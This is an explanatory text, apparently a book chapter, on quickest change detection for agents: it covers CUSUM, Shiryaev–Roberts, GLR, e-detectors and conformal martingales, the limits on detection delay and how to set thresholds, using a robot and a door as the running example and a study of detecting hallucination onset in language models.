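The third step requires a finite average wait, but an infinite wait would also satisfy the bound. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* also describes R as a bettor's balance. The bettor adds a dollar before every push and stakes the whole balance at odds that are fair if the door is unchanged. In that case, the bettor has put in n dollars after n pushes and holds n dollars on average, so reaching a balance of $1,000 takes at least 1,000 pushes on average. If the door has changed, the odds favour the bettor and the balance reaches $1,000 sooner on average.

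The jammed door provides an exact check. The ratio is 10 for a failure and 0 for a success, so R rises to 10, 110 and 1,110 over three straight failures and returns to zero after any success. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm always comes when R is exactly 1,110, so the average wait must be 1,110 pushes, matching the figure for the three-failure rule. When the new model is a drop to 60%, the value of R at the alarm can vary. R is below 1,000 on the push before the alarm, so it can't exceed 4 × 1,001 at the alarm, and the average wait for Shiryaev–Roberts is between 1,000 and 4,004 pushes.

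*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) proves the same kind of guarantee for CUSUM with an argument that resembles a series of Wald tests. Each excursion of W from zero ends when W either returns to zero or reaches the threshold. By the gambler's argument, the chance that it reaches the threshold is at most e⁻ʰ. A false alarm therefore takes at least eʰ excursions on average, and each excursion lasts at least one observation. This proof requires independent observations, but the martingale proof doesn't.

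A detector that averages 1,000 pushes before a false alarm can still raise one much sooner. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution. With an average of 1,000 pushes, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% within the first 100 pushes and 63% within the first 1,000.

The bound also requires the old model to be right. If the robot believes the door opens 90% of the time but it has always opened 85% of the time, the average ratio is 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 2/3, or about 1.17, and the first step of the proof fails. False alarms can then happen more often than the bound allows.

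### When each observation depends on the agent's action

A robot does more than push one door. It drives along corridors, opens some doors and shuts others, and its next state depends on where it is and what it does. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same detectors to such an agent by treating every *transition* as an observation. If the agent is in state s, takes action a and ends up in state s′, the likelihood ratio is

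L = T₁(s, a, s′) / T₀(s, a, s′)

where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' probabilities of that transition. The recursions for W, p and R don't change, but the robot has to look up a different ratio for each pair of state and action. Suppose a swollen frame makes the door harder to open and also slightly harder to shut.

| Action | Result | Old probability | New probability | Likelihood ratio |
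|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the closed door | Opens | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| Push the closed door | Stays closed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Pull the open door shut | Shuts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8/9 |
| Pull the open door shut | Stays open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Drive down the corridor | Any | Same | Same | 1 |

For both door actions, the ratios average 1 under the old model. The same is true for any state and action, provided every outcome possible under the new model is also possible under the old one. The bound of eʰ therefore holds even though the observations depend on one another, as long as the agent chooses its actions using only what it has already seen. If an observation is impossible under the old model but possible under the new one, its ratio is infinite and the alarm comes immediately.

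The detectors react differently to transitions that carry no evidence. In the corridor the ratio is 1, so CUSUM doesn't move. Shiryaev's probability keeps rising, since the door could have changed while the robot was elsewhere. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, it passes 50% after 693 steps in the corridor. Shiryaev–Roberts adds 1 at every step, so it would reach a threshold of 1,000 after 1,000 steps even if the robot never touched the door. That alarm is consistent with the guarantee of 1,000 steps on average before a false alarm, but it is hardly useful. A robot that uses R should update it only when the two models give different probabilities for the action's outcomes.

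If the robot sees the door through an unreliable sensor, it must compare the probabilities of the readings. If someone shuts the door after each attempt, the sensor from earlier reads "closed" after 44% of pushes at the 90% door and 56% of pushes at the 60% door. A "closed" reading therefore has a ratio of only 1.27 and adds 0.241 to W. The robot would need 29 "closed" readings in a row to reach ln 1000, while five failures would be enough with a perfect sensor.

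### Does a detector need a hazard rate?

Statisticians disagree about whether to treat the time of the change as random. The Bayesian approach gives it a probability distribution, usually one with a constant hazard rate, and Shiryaev's rule minimises the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. The minimax approach treats the time as fixed but unknown and limits the worst-case delay while keeping γ, the average time to a false alarm, above a chosen value. CUSUM is the best rule under a version of this criterion that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971.

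With the Bayesian approach, a robot that finds p is 73% can use that probability to weigh calling a technician against continuing to push. The threshold is also easy to interpret. If the robot stops only when p reaches 99%, there is at most a 1% chance that its alarm is false, provided the hazard rate and both models are right. Knowing the hazard rate can also shorten the delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (Cooper and Meyn, 2025) cites a result that CUSUM's average delay exceeds the optimum by a factor that depends on the distribution of the change time. For the drop to 60%, in the limit of very rare false alarms, the excess is about 0.3% for a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3% for 1 in 100.

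The main objection is that the agent often has no basis for a hazard rate. Banerjee and colleagues make this point about practical problems and note that a Bayesian formulation can't be defined without a distribution for the time of the change. The chance of a change after three failures ranged from 0.2% to 68% depending on the rate, so a robot with the wrong rate would report a precise but unreliable probability.

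The minimax approach avoids this because the guarantee on γ holds without any assumption about when changes happen. In general, no single rule has the shortest delay for every possible change time, so a designer who won't assign probabilities to those times needs another way to compare rules. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that this is why the minimax approach looks at the worst case.

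Critics argue that Lorden's worst case is too pessimistic because it assumes both the worst moment for the change and the worst possible observations before it. According to *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), the criterion makes sense if the time of the change may depend on the agent's observations in a way the designer doesn't know. For example, a saboteur might watch the robot and swap the lock when the robot's CUSUM is at zero. For changes that are independent of the observations, such as a frame swelling in damp weather, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages over the earlier observations. The 2008 paper also suggests that a more accurate description of when changes can occur might allow a detector to beat CUSUM.

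Halme and Koivunen compared the two approaches in a simulation. They used a stream of bell-curve measurements whose mean rose by half a standard deviation, and set each detector's threshold so that γ was 1,000. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, which occurred when the change came at the start, while the statistics were still at zero. For many later changes, Shiryaev–Roberts and Shiryaev's rule were faster. Shiryaev's rule performed similarly to Shiryaev–Roberts whether it assumed a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, so the assumed rate had little effect on the delay in this simulation, where the detectors were matched on false alarms. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay for a change in the distant future if the agent restarts it after each false alarm.

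The hazard rate matters much more when the robot has to interpret an alarm. A minimax detector controls how often false alarms occur, but that doesn't determine what share of alarms are false. If doors jam once in 100,000 pushes, a technician who answers the three-failure rule's alarms will make about 90 wasted trips for every real jam. If they jam once in 100 pushes, most trips will find a real jam. The robot can run CUSUM without knowing how often doors jam, but it can't tell how likely an alarm is to be real.

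## How long must an agent wait, and where should the threshold be?

Suppose a robot pushes a door open and can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 pushes on average. If the door has jammed for good, three pushes are enough to detect the change. If the success rate has slipped from 90% to 85%, even the best detector needs about 145 pushes on average. The delay depends mainly on how much the outcomes have changed, and less on how rare false alarms have to be.

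### The shortest possible delay

After a drop to 60%, each push adds 0.311 on average to the CUSUM total W. The total therefore takes about 6.91/0.311, or 22 pushes, to reach a threshold of ln 1000. The figure of 0.311 is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the new model from the old one, the average log likelihood ratio per observation when the new model is true:

D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

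In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, for a mean time to false alarm of γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / D

as γ grows, and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves it. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, describe two later results. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly the best rule under Lorden's criterion for every γ, if the designer sets the threshold so that the mean time to false alarm equals γ. Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's limit in 1998 to observations that depend on one another, provided that the average evidence per observation settles down to a constant.

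Banerjee and colleagues apply Lai's extension to planning agents, whose next state depends on their current one, and average D over all the agent's transitions. If a robot pushes the door on only one step in ten and learns nothing on the others, D is a tenth as large and the 22 pushes take about 220 steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, prove that the delay need not grow faster than ln γ even if the agent starts without knowing either model. Their detector compares batches of transitions with a reference batch from the old process.

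The table applies the formula to the door and adds CUSUM's actual average delay when its threshold is set to make γ about 1,000.

| The changed door opens | D per push | Formula, γ = 1,000 | Formula, γ = 1,000,000 | CUSUM's actual delay, γ ≈ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.303 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 times in 10 | 1.363 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.311 | 22 | 44 | 14 |
| 85 times in 100 | 0.0122 | 565 | 1,129 | 145 |

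The size of the change matters most because D shrinks roughly with its square. The drop to 85% is a sixth as large as the drop to 60%, but D is about 25 times smaller. By contrast, the wait grows only with the logarithm of γ because, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, CUSUM's mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while its delay grows only in proportion to it. By the formula, making false alarms 1,000 times rarer only doubles a robot's wait.

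### Why no detector can beat the limit

The proof compares what a detector does before and after a change. For any detector with a γ of one million, false alarms are so rare that there must be some moment when the chance of one in the next 22 pushes is at most 22 in a million.

Suppose the door changes at that moment. The change multiplies the probability of each sequence of successes and failures by its likelihood ratio. Over 22 pushes the log likelihood ratio averages 6.85, a ratio of about 940. If every sequence had that ratio, the chance of an alarm within 22 pushes of the change would be at most 22 × 940 in a million, or about 2%, so the detector would almost always need longer. The same reasoning works for any window clearly shorter than ln γ / D, which is 44 pushes here.

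Over 22 pushes, the log likelihood ratio typically differs from its average of 6.85 by about 4 in either direction, so some runs of failures justify an early alarm. As γ grows, the evidence needed grows faster than this spread, so the formula becomes more accurate, though it is exact only in the limit.

### Where the formula misleads

At ordinary values of γ, the formula isn't a strict minimum. The rule that waits for three straight failures has a γ of 1,110. It detects a drop in the success rate to two in ten after 4.8 pushes on average, which is below the formula's 5.1.

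The formula overstates the delay for small changes because a threshold of h guarantees at least eʰ observations between false alarms, and the true number can be much larger. For a drop to 85%, a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 raises a false alarm only about once in 100,000 pushes. The designer can lower the threshold to about 2.5 and still keep γ at 1,000, which cuts the delay to 145 pushes.

The formula also has an error in the other direction, because the total usually jumps past the threshold and the formula leaves out the excess. At the 60% door, one failure adds 1.386 to the total, so the excess adds at most 4.5 pushes to the average wait. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes his 1970 proof that, for observations of any size, the average excess is at most the average squared positive step divided by the average step.

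The formula predicts more reliably how much a change in γ adds to the delay. In Halme and Koivunen's bell-curve simulation, D was 0.125, and the worst-case delay plotted against ln γ was a straight line with a slope of 1/D, as the theory predicts. At the door, raising γ from 1,000 to a million increases the actual delay from 14 to about 36 pushes for a drop to 60%, and from 145 to about 680 for a drop to 85%. These increases of about 22 and 535 pushes are close to the formula's 22 and 565, although the second delay grew almost fivefold instead of doubling.

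The formula fails when a change is very hard to detect. If the door drops from 90% to 89%, the formula gives a delay of 12,800 pushes at a γ of 1,000. A robot that ignores the door and raises an alarm with a chance of one in 1,000 before each push also has a γ of 1,000, but an average delay of only 1,000 pushes. A designer who gets a delay longer than γ should conclude that the detector can't find this change at the chosen rate of false alarms.

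At the other extreme, an observation that was impossible before the change makes D infinite, and the formula gives a delay of zero. The real delay is the time until that observation occurs. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that in this case the delay stays below a fixed limit however large γ is. For example, if a third die is added in Monopoly, it takes about four rolls on average to get a total of 13 or more.

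The limit also assumes that the agent knows the old model exactly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives a version for an agent that knows only a range of possible old models. D becomes the smallest divergence between the new model and any model in the range. If the robot knows only that the door used to open between 80% and 90% of the time, D for a drop to 60% falls from 0.311 to 0.105, and the number of pushes rises from 22 to 66.

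### When a detector uses the wrong score

A detector can reach the limit only if it adds up the correct log likelihood ratios. For example, the three-failure rule takes an average of 24 pushes to detect a drop to 60%, compared with 14 for a CUSUM built for that drop.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measures this loss when the correct ratios are unknown. A *hallucination* here is a stretch of made-up text in a language model's output, which the detector should flag soon after it starts. Itkin tested on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination, with 33 measurements for each *token* (a word or part of a word). The estimated D was 3.5 per token, so the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at a γ of 100.

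A neural network trained to label each token took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the hallucinations it caught, but every detector in the test caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin shows that a detector's delay is roughly ln γ divided by the evidence its score extracts per observation, which can't exceed D. The network's score extracted only D/4.5. Itkin attributes most of the remaining gap between the predicted and measured delays, about a factor of two, to the formula being inaccurate over such short stretches.

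The 1.3-token minimum is uncertain because Itkin estimated D by assuming that the measurements follow independent bell curves. Itkin calls that model wrong for these data, and a detector built on it took 41 tokens to raise an alarm. Hallucinated stretches average only 11 tokens, so in practice the alarm often comes when the stretch is nearly over.

### Watching many things at once

A planning agent has many actions, often called *operators*, and any of them could change. Suppose a building's control system monitors 1,000 doors, and a robot pushes each door once per time step. If each door has its own detector with a γ of 1,000 pushes, the system will get about one false alarm per step. For the system to average 1,000 steps between false alarms, each detector needs a γ of about one million. By the formula, the delay for a drop to 60% then rises from 22 pushes to 44. This is a small increase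 for monitoring 1,000 times as many doors, but for a drop to 85% the delay grows by more than 500 pushes.

A single robot that uses one operator at a time doesn't need this adjustment. Only one detector gets new data at each step, so 1,000 detectors with a γ of 1,000 attempts each still produce about one false alarm per 1,000 steps in total. But the robot can take many steps to detect a change, because it rarely uses any particular operator. If it uses all 1,000 equally often, 22 attempts at one door take 22,000 steps.

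Halme and Koivunen note that limited power or bandwidth often prevents a system with many sensors from receiving data from all of them at once. This lengthens the detection delay, though the system can recover some of the loss by choosing which sensors to read based on earlier data. Several streams can speed up detection if the same event affects all of them. If damp weather swells ten similar doors on the same day, each round of pushes provides ten times the evidence, and a detector that combines all ten could catch a drop to 60% within two or three rounds.

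### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a door changes once in 10,000 pushes on average, and its detector has a γ of 1,000. There will be about ten false alarms for every real change, so only about one alarm in 11, or 9%, will be real. This *base-rate effect* also explains the technician's wasted trips to doors that rarely jam. It doesn't mean the detector is badly designed, because no detector could produce fewer false alarms without a longer delay.

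For 90% of alarms to be real, γ would have to be 90,000. For a drop to 60%, this would add ln 90 / 0.311 ≈ 14.5 pushes to the delay, raising it from about 14 to about 29. For a drop to 85%, it would add more than 300.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, C the cost of each push between a change and the alarm, and M the average number of pushes between changes. For each real change, the robot pays about F × M / γ for false alarms and about C × ln γ / D for delay. The total is lowest when

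γ = (F / C) × M × D

Suppose a needless call to a technician is as bad as 50 pushes at a changed door, and the door drops to 60% once in 10,000 pushes. The best γ is then 50 × 10,000 × 0.311, or about 155,000. The robot takes about 30 pushes to detect each change, and false alarms add the equivalent of only about three more pushes per change. With a γ of 1,000, it would detect each change 16 pushes sooner but make ten needless calls, which are as bad as 500 pushes.

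If the technician is next door and a needless call is no worse than one push, the best γ is about 3,100. About three in four alarms are then false, but the robot is still right to raise them.

Small changes take much longer to detect, but they cause fewer extra failures per push in the meantime. At a γ of 1,000, before the alarm goes off, a jammed door causes 2.7 more failures than expected, a drop to 60% causes about 4, and a drop to 85% causes about 7. The delays in the three cases differ by a factor of almost 50, but the harm differs by less than a factor of three, as long as every failure is about equally harmful.

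If the hazard rate is known, the designer can include penalties for false alarms and delay in the Bayesian calculation. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe Shiryaev's rule as assigning a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and a fixed penalty c to each observation after the change. A larger c lowers the probability at which the robot should raise the alarm, though designers usually have to find that threshold numerically.

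### Other ways to measure false alarms

A detector can have a long mean time to false alarm and still often raise one early. Suppose a detector tosses a coin when it is switched on, raises an alarm immediately on heads, and otherwise runs with a γ of 2,000. Its mean time to false alarm is 1,000, but half the time it raises a false alarm on the first push. Lai proposed limiting the chance of a false alarm within any window of a given length, which would rule this detector out.

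The threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per text or per token. Itkin's texts are about 120 tokens long, so a detector has about 120 chances per text to raise a false alarm. A limit of one false alarm per 100 texts is therefore about 120 times stricter than one per 100 tokens, and a designer who confuses the two will expect much shorter delays than are possible.

The usual measure in the Bayesian approach is the *probability of false alarm*, the chance that the alarm comes before the change. Banerjee and colleagues cite a formula for the shortest average delay when this probability is limited to ζ. The formula is ln(1/ζ) / (D + d), where d is −ln(1 − ρ) for a constant hazard rate ρ. With ζ at 1% and ρ at 1 in 1,000, the delay for a drop to 60% is 15 pushes.

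This formula is also exact only in the limit, and here it understates the delay. A robot that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and must reach 99 to 1 needs a combined likelihood ratio of 99,000. That takes about 37 pushes at the average rate, or somewhat fewer because the robot adds up the ratios for every possible time of the change.

Neither measure accounts for how early a false alarm is. Cooper and Meyn argue that an alarm shortly before a change often does little harm. They replace the probability of false alarm with *detection eagerness*, the average number of steps by which the alarm precedes the change, counting late alarms as zero. They minimise the average delay plus κ times the eagerness, where κ sets how much worse it is to be early than late. This suits a worn hinge, since replacing it ten pushes before it fails wastes almost nothing, while replacing it 10,000 pushes early wastes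 most of its life. It suits a lock that someone may swap at any moment less well, because a technician who arrives just before the swap has still made a wasted trip. Halme and Koivunen describe a similar measure for machine parts and report that Shiryaev's rule is the best for it under some conditions.

Delay can also become more harmful the longer it lasts, as when a fault spreads through a power grid. Halme and Koivunen describe H. Vincent Poor's rule for a penalty that grows by a factor of β with each observation. The rule is a CUSUM that adds ln β at every step, so it moves towards an alarm more quickly. Each observation may also carry its own penalty. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, includes this penalty and lets the agent choose when to look next as well as when to raise the alarm.

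### Rare disasters

The hardest changes to detect in time are changes in the rate of very rare, very harmful events. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling down a stairwell, and a worn wheel raises it to one in 10,000. A fall is 100 times as likely under the new model and adds 4.6 to W, while a step without a fall subtracts about 0.0001. D is 0.00036 per step, so the formula gives a wait of about 19,000 steps at a γ of 1,000, during which the robot would fall about twice on average.

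The 19,000 steps are not a true minimum, because the lottery detector would raise an alarm after 1,000 steps on average. But a designer wouldn't want to stop a robot once every 1,000 steps because of an event that normally happens once in a million steps. A CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 raises an alarm only when two falls happen within about 23,000 steps of each other, and it averages more than 40 million steps between false alarms. The most sensitive CUSUM raises an alarm at the first fall, so it averages one million steps between false alarms and has an average delay of 10,000 steps.

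No CUSUM built on these two models can raise an alarm before the first fall, because each step without a fall is slight evidence against a change. A robot that also knows the hazard rate can estimate the chance that its wheel is already worn. If wheels wear out at a rate of one in a million steps, that chance is about 1% even after a long period without falls. This doubles the robot's overall chance of falling on the next step, because a worn wheel makes a fall 100 times as likely. The first fall raises the chance of a worn wheel to about 50%. If a fall would be very harmful, it may be worth checking the wheel while the chance is still 1%.

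An agent may also need to show that a disaster rate is low to begin with. If an event with a constant rate has never occurred in n independent trials, a 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. It works because an event with a rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of not occurring in n trials. A robot therefore needs about three million steps without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that it falls less than once per million steps on average.

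In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to autonomous cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The calculation assumes a constant death rate, so if engineers change the software halfway, the earlier miles may be weak evidence about the new version.

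### Shortening the wait

A fleet can gather evidence faster than a single robot. If 100 robots work under the same conditions and the same fault affects all of them, 19,000 steps of combined experience take only 190 steps per robot. On average, the robots will still fall about twice in total before the alarm, because the amount of evidence needed hasn't changed.

Knowing when a change is likely also helps. If someone repaired the door last night, the robot might start with odds of a change of one in ten rather than one in 1,000. This has the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 100, which would take about 15 pushes to reach at the 60% door. The robot should raise its odds of a change after a repair or a software update, but this doesn't help it with changes nobody knows about.

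An agent can reduce the number of disasters before the alarm by monitoring *precursors*, events that share the disaster's causes but are more common. Suppose the robot skids near the stairs on one step in 10,000, and one skid in 100 ends in a fall. If worn wheels make skids 100 times as common, D for skids is 0.036 per step, and the formula gives a delay of about 190 steps, compared with 19,000 when the agent monitors only falls. The chance of a fall in those 190 steps is about 2%.

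The robot can rely on skids only if their link to falls stays the same. Suppose someone removes the railing, so that every skid near the stairs now ends in a fall. The fall rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the same increase as before, but the number of skids doesn't change, so a detector that counts only skids won't detect the change.

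## What if the agent does not know what change to expect?

The detectors described so far need a specific new model, and they work badly if that model is wrong. Suppose a robot runs a CUSUM designed for a drop to 60% in how often the door opens, but the rate falls only to 85%. The total W falls by 0.137 per push on average, so only an unusually bad run of failures can trigger the alarm. W rises on average only if the door opens less than about 77% of the time. An agent that can't specify the new model in advance has to estimate one from the data or use a test that doesn't need one. Either way, it usually waits longer for an alarm than it would with a detector designed for the change that occurred.

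### Searching for the best-fitting change

CUSUM already searches over the possible dates of a change. The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) also searches over the possible new models. At the door, the robot does the following after each push:

1. It picks a possible date for the change and counts the pushes since then, m, and the failures among them, f.
2. It takes f/m as the new failure rate, because no other rate makes those pushes more probable.
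3. It calculates the log likelihood ratio of this fitted model against the old one.
4. It repeats this for every date and raises an alarm if the largest result reaches the threshold.

For the sequence F F S F F S F F, the best estimate is that the change happened before the first push. The fitted failure rate is 75%, and the log ratio is 9.5, compared with 7.5 for the CUSUM designed for a drop in the success rate to 60%. The GLR also detects when someone has propped the door open, since 66 straight successes give a log ratio of just over ln 1000 in favour of a door that always opens.

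The drawback is that a model fitted after the fact always looks better than it should. For a single push, the best-fitting ratio is 10 after a failure and 1.11 after a success, which averages 2 if the door has not changed, whereas a ratio that the robot fixes in advance averages 1. For one roll of a die, the best-fitting ratio averages 6. The gambler's argument therefore no longer applies, and a threshold of h no longer guarantees eʰ pushes between false alarms. With a threshold of ln 1000, the GLR raises an alarm after three straight failures, five failures in seven pushes, 66 straight successes or any of many longer patterns. Together, these patterns cause a false alarm slightly more often than once per 1,000 pushes. The designer has to raise the threshold, usually using simulations or approximations that hold for large γ.

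For simple models such as the door's, Lorden proved in 1971 that the GLR's delay approaches ln γ / D as γ grows, whichever change occurs. But the robot generally has to keep its whole record, because the change could have happened at any past push. To save memory and computation, it can consider only the last w pushes. According to *Sequential change-point detection*, the delay still approaches the same limit if w is at least ln γ / D for the smallest change that matters, so the designer has to decide in advance how small a change to look for.

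An *adaptive CUSUM* avoids the bias by scoring each push with an estimate of the new failure rate made only from earlier pushes. Since the robot fixes the estimate before it sees the outcome, the ratio averages 1 at an unchanged door, and the guarantee of eʰ pushes holds again. The window for the estimate grows with the square root of ln γ and can be much shorter than the GLR's, because a rough estimate takes fewer observations than convincing evidence does.

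### Comparing recent data with old data

A simpler approach is to compare a window of recent observations with what the old process usually produces. Suppose the robot raises an alarm whenever at least seven of its last 20 pushes failed. At an unchanged door, any given window has a 0.24% chance of triggering the alarm. After the success rate drops to 60%, the chance is 75%, but after a drop to 85% it is only about 2%. A longer window would detect the smaller drop more reliably and the larger one more slowly. A fixed window doesn't search over possible change dates as CUSUM does, so its delay stays above the limit of ln γ / D.

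The same comparison can work for data that are much harder to count, such as camera images, if the agent has a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two observations are. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses the average similarity within each batch of data and between the two batches:

MMD² = average within recent + average within old − 2 × average between recent and old

Suppose the kernel is 1 for two identical outcomes and 0 for two different ones. If the probability of one of two possible outcomes drops from 90% to 60%, MMD² is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. With a suitable kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so in principle it can detect any change. An MMD estimated from real batches also varies by chance, so the batches have to be large enough for a change to stand out.

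An agent that compares single states can still miss a change in how one state leads to the next. Suppose a hallway door is open half the time and has a 90% chance of staying as it is from one hour to the next. If that chance falls to 50%, the robot still finds the door open in half of all hours, but the share of consecutive pairs of hours in which it is open both times falls from 45% to 25%. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the MMD to pairs of successive states. They subtract a constant from each batch's MMD and add the result to a CUSUM-style total.

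The bound on the delay grows with the batch size. The total rises only if the constant is smaller than the MMD that the change produces. The detector needs no model of either process, but its designer still has to assume a minimum size for the change.

### Tracking the time since the last change

The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the single old model with a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. It needs a hazard rate H and an initial belief about what a process might look like after a change. Adams and MacKay mention a robot that finds a door closed as one possible use.

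For each run length r, the robot stores a weight w(r), which is the joint probability of that run length and all the data so far. It also calculates π(r), the probability that the last r pushes alone would give to the outcome it has just seen. If the robot starts each run with no idea of the door's success rate, π(r) comes from the rule of succession, (successes + 1)/(r + 2) for a success. After each push, it updates the weights:

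new w(r + 1) = w(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

new w(0) = the sum over all r of w(r) × π(r) × H

The first line covers the possibility that the run continues, and the second covers the possibility that it has just ended. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability of its run length.

Suppose a door has opened on 90% of tries over a long record, and the robot then sees ten successes followed by three failures. If a new run began just before the first failure, the three failures have probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. These multiply to 1/4, which is 250 times the old model's probability of 0.001. Adding the ratios for the other recent dates on which a run could have begun brings the total to about 390. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of a recent change is roughly one in four, compared with 17% for a robot that assumed a drop to 60%. The estimate is higher for the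 robot that assumes no particular new rate because the changes it considers include a jammed door.

With this method, the agent keeps learning the old model while it looks for changes, and it can work out how much of its record to use for predictions. Adams and MacKay applied the method, without major modifications, to measurements from an oil well, daily stock returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. The amount of computation grows with the length of the record, but the agent can usually reduce it by dropping run lengths whose probability is negligible.

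It gives no guarantee on γ, because its probabilities are right only if H and the initial belief are right. It also has to relearn the door's behaviour after every supposed change. When a door drops only slightly, a short new run predicts worse than the old one for a while, which delays detection.

### Detectors built around the false-alarm guarantee

Another group of methods starts with a guarantee on false alarms and then tries to shorten the delay. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines an *e-detector* for a set of possible old models. It is a running number M that never falls below zero and whose average when the agent stops is at most the average number of observations so far. This must hold whenever the agent stops and whichever of the old models is true. If the robot stops when M reaches 1,000, it therefore waits at least 1,000 pushes on average before a false alarm.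 The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R meets this condition.

An agent can build an e-detector without knowing the old model exactly. Suppose the robot only knows that the unchanged door opens at least 80% of the time. It can replace the likelihood ratio in R with a factor of 2 for each failure and 0.75 for each success. These factors average 1 if the door opens 80% of the time and 0.875 if it opens 90% of the time, so the guarantee holds in both cases. It also holds if the success rate varies from push to push, as long as it stays at or above 80%.

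With these factors, the robot detects a drop to 60% after 66 pushes, the delay given earlier for a door with an uncertain old rate. Factors of 2.6 and 0.6 also satisfy the guarantee. They take about 91 pushes to detect that drop, but they detect a jammed door faster. The robot can use both pairs, because the average of two e-detectors is also an e-detector. Each has half the weight, so the average needs at most ln 2 more evidence than the better one, which adds about seven pushes for a drop to 60%.

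Shin and colleagues tested the idea on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined the old process as any with an average score difference of at most −1 per game, and looked for a rise above +1. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points, and they set γ to at least 1,000 games. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

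### Using ranks instead of probabilities

*Conformal* detectors need even less information about the old process, because they use only the rank of each observation among those before it. They assume that, without a change, the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely. A *conformal test martingale*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works as follows:

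1. The agent gives each observation a score, such as the time a door took to open.
2. It calculates the share of scores so far that are lower than the new one, and breaks ties at random. This is the conformal p-value.
3. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the old process was.
4. The agent starts with $1 and bets on the p-values being uneven, for example by backing high ones. The bets are fair if nothing has changed.
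5. It raises an alarm when its money reaches a set amount.

By the gambler's argument, a target of $100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. This is stricter than a limit on γ, because most robots with this detector would never raise an alarm at an unchanged door. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these methods, distinguishes the martingale from ordinary outlier tests. An outlier test checks whether one observation is unusual, while the martingale tests whether the whole stream still behaves like the same process.

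The delay can be very long. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the bettor may lose most of the money before the change and then have to win it back, much as old successes delayed Wald's test. In one of the paper's examples, numbers that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 start to lean slightly towards 1, and the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. If the change comes after a million observations, detecting it takes at least about 90,000 more. The best possible delay is of the order of ln T / D, where T is the time of the change, or about 340 observations in this case. Vovk's versions for a fixed γ, which resemble CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, can have delays that grow with the square root of γ instead of its logarithm.

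Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a new bet at every past date and spread the money over a growing list of betting rules. Their detector also uses recent ranks to learn which have become more common, and reorders the ranks so the bets can exploit this. For independent observations, they prove that the detector's delay approaches ln γ / D for large γ and late changes, the same limit as for a detector that knows both models. *Sequential change-point detection* had stated the opposite belief in 2022, that no method without a model of the data could match that limit.

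The result is recent and asymptotic, and the experiments use simulated data. In one test, the mean of a bell curve rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and a simpler version with fixed scores detected the change about 350 times faster than Vovk's method when the change came at the latest point tested. The full method needs a lot of computation as written, since it updates about t²/2 separate bets at step t, or half a million after 1,000 pushes.

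Some changes still cannot be detected reliably. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% for every possible process, then at any fixed date there are changes that it detects with a probability of barely more than 1%. Suppose a robot has just arrived in a building, and a door changes after the robot's fifth push. Only those five pushes can distinguish the door from one that was always in its new condition, because later pushes give no information about what the door used to be like.

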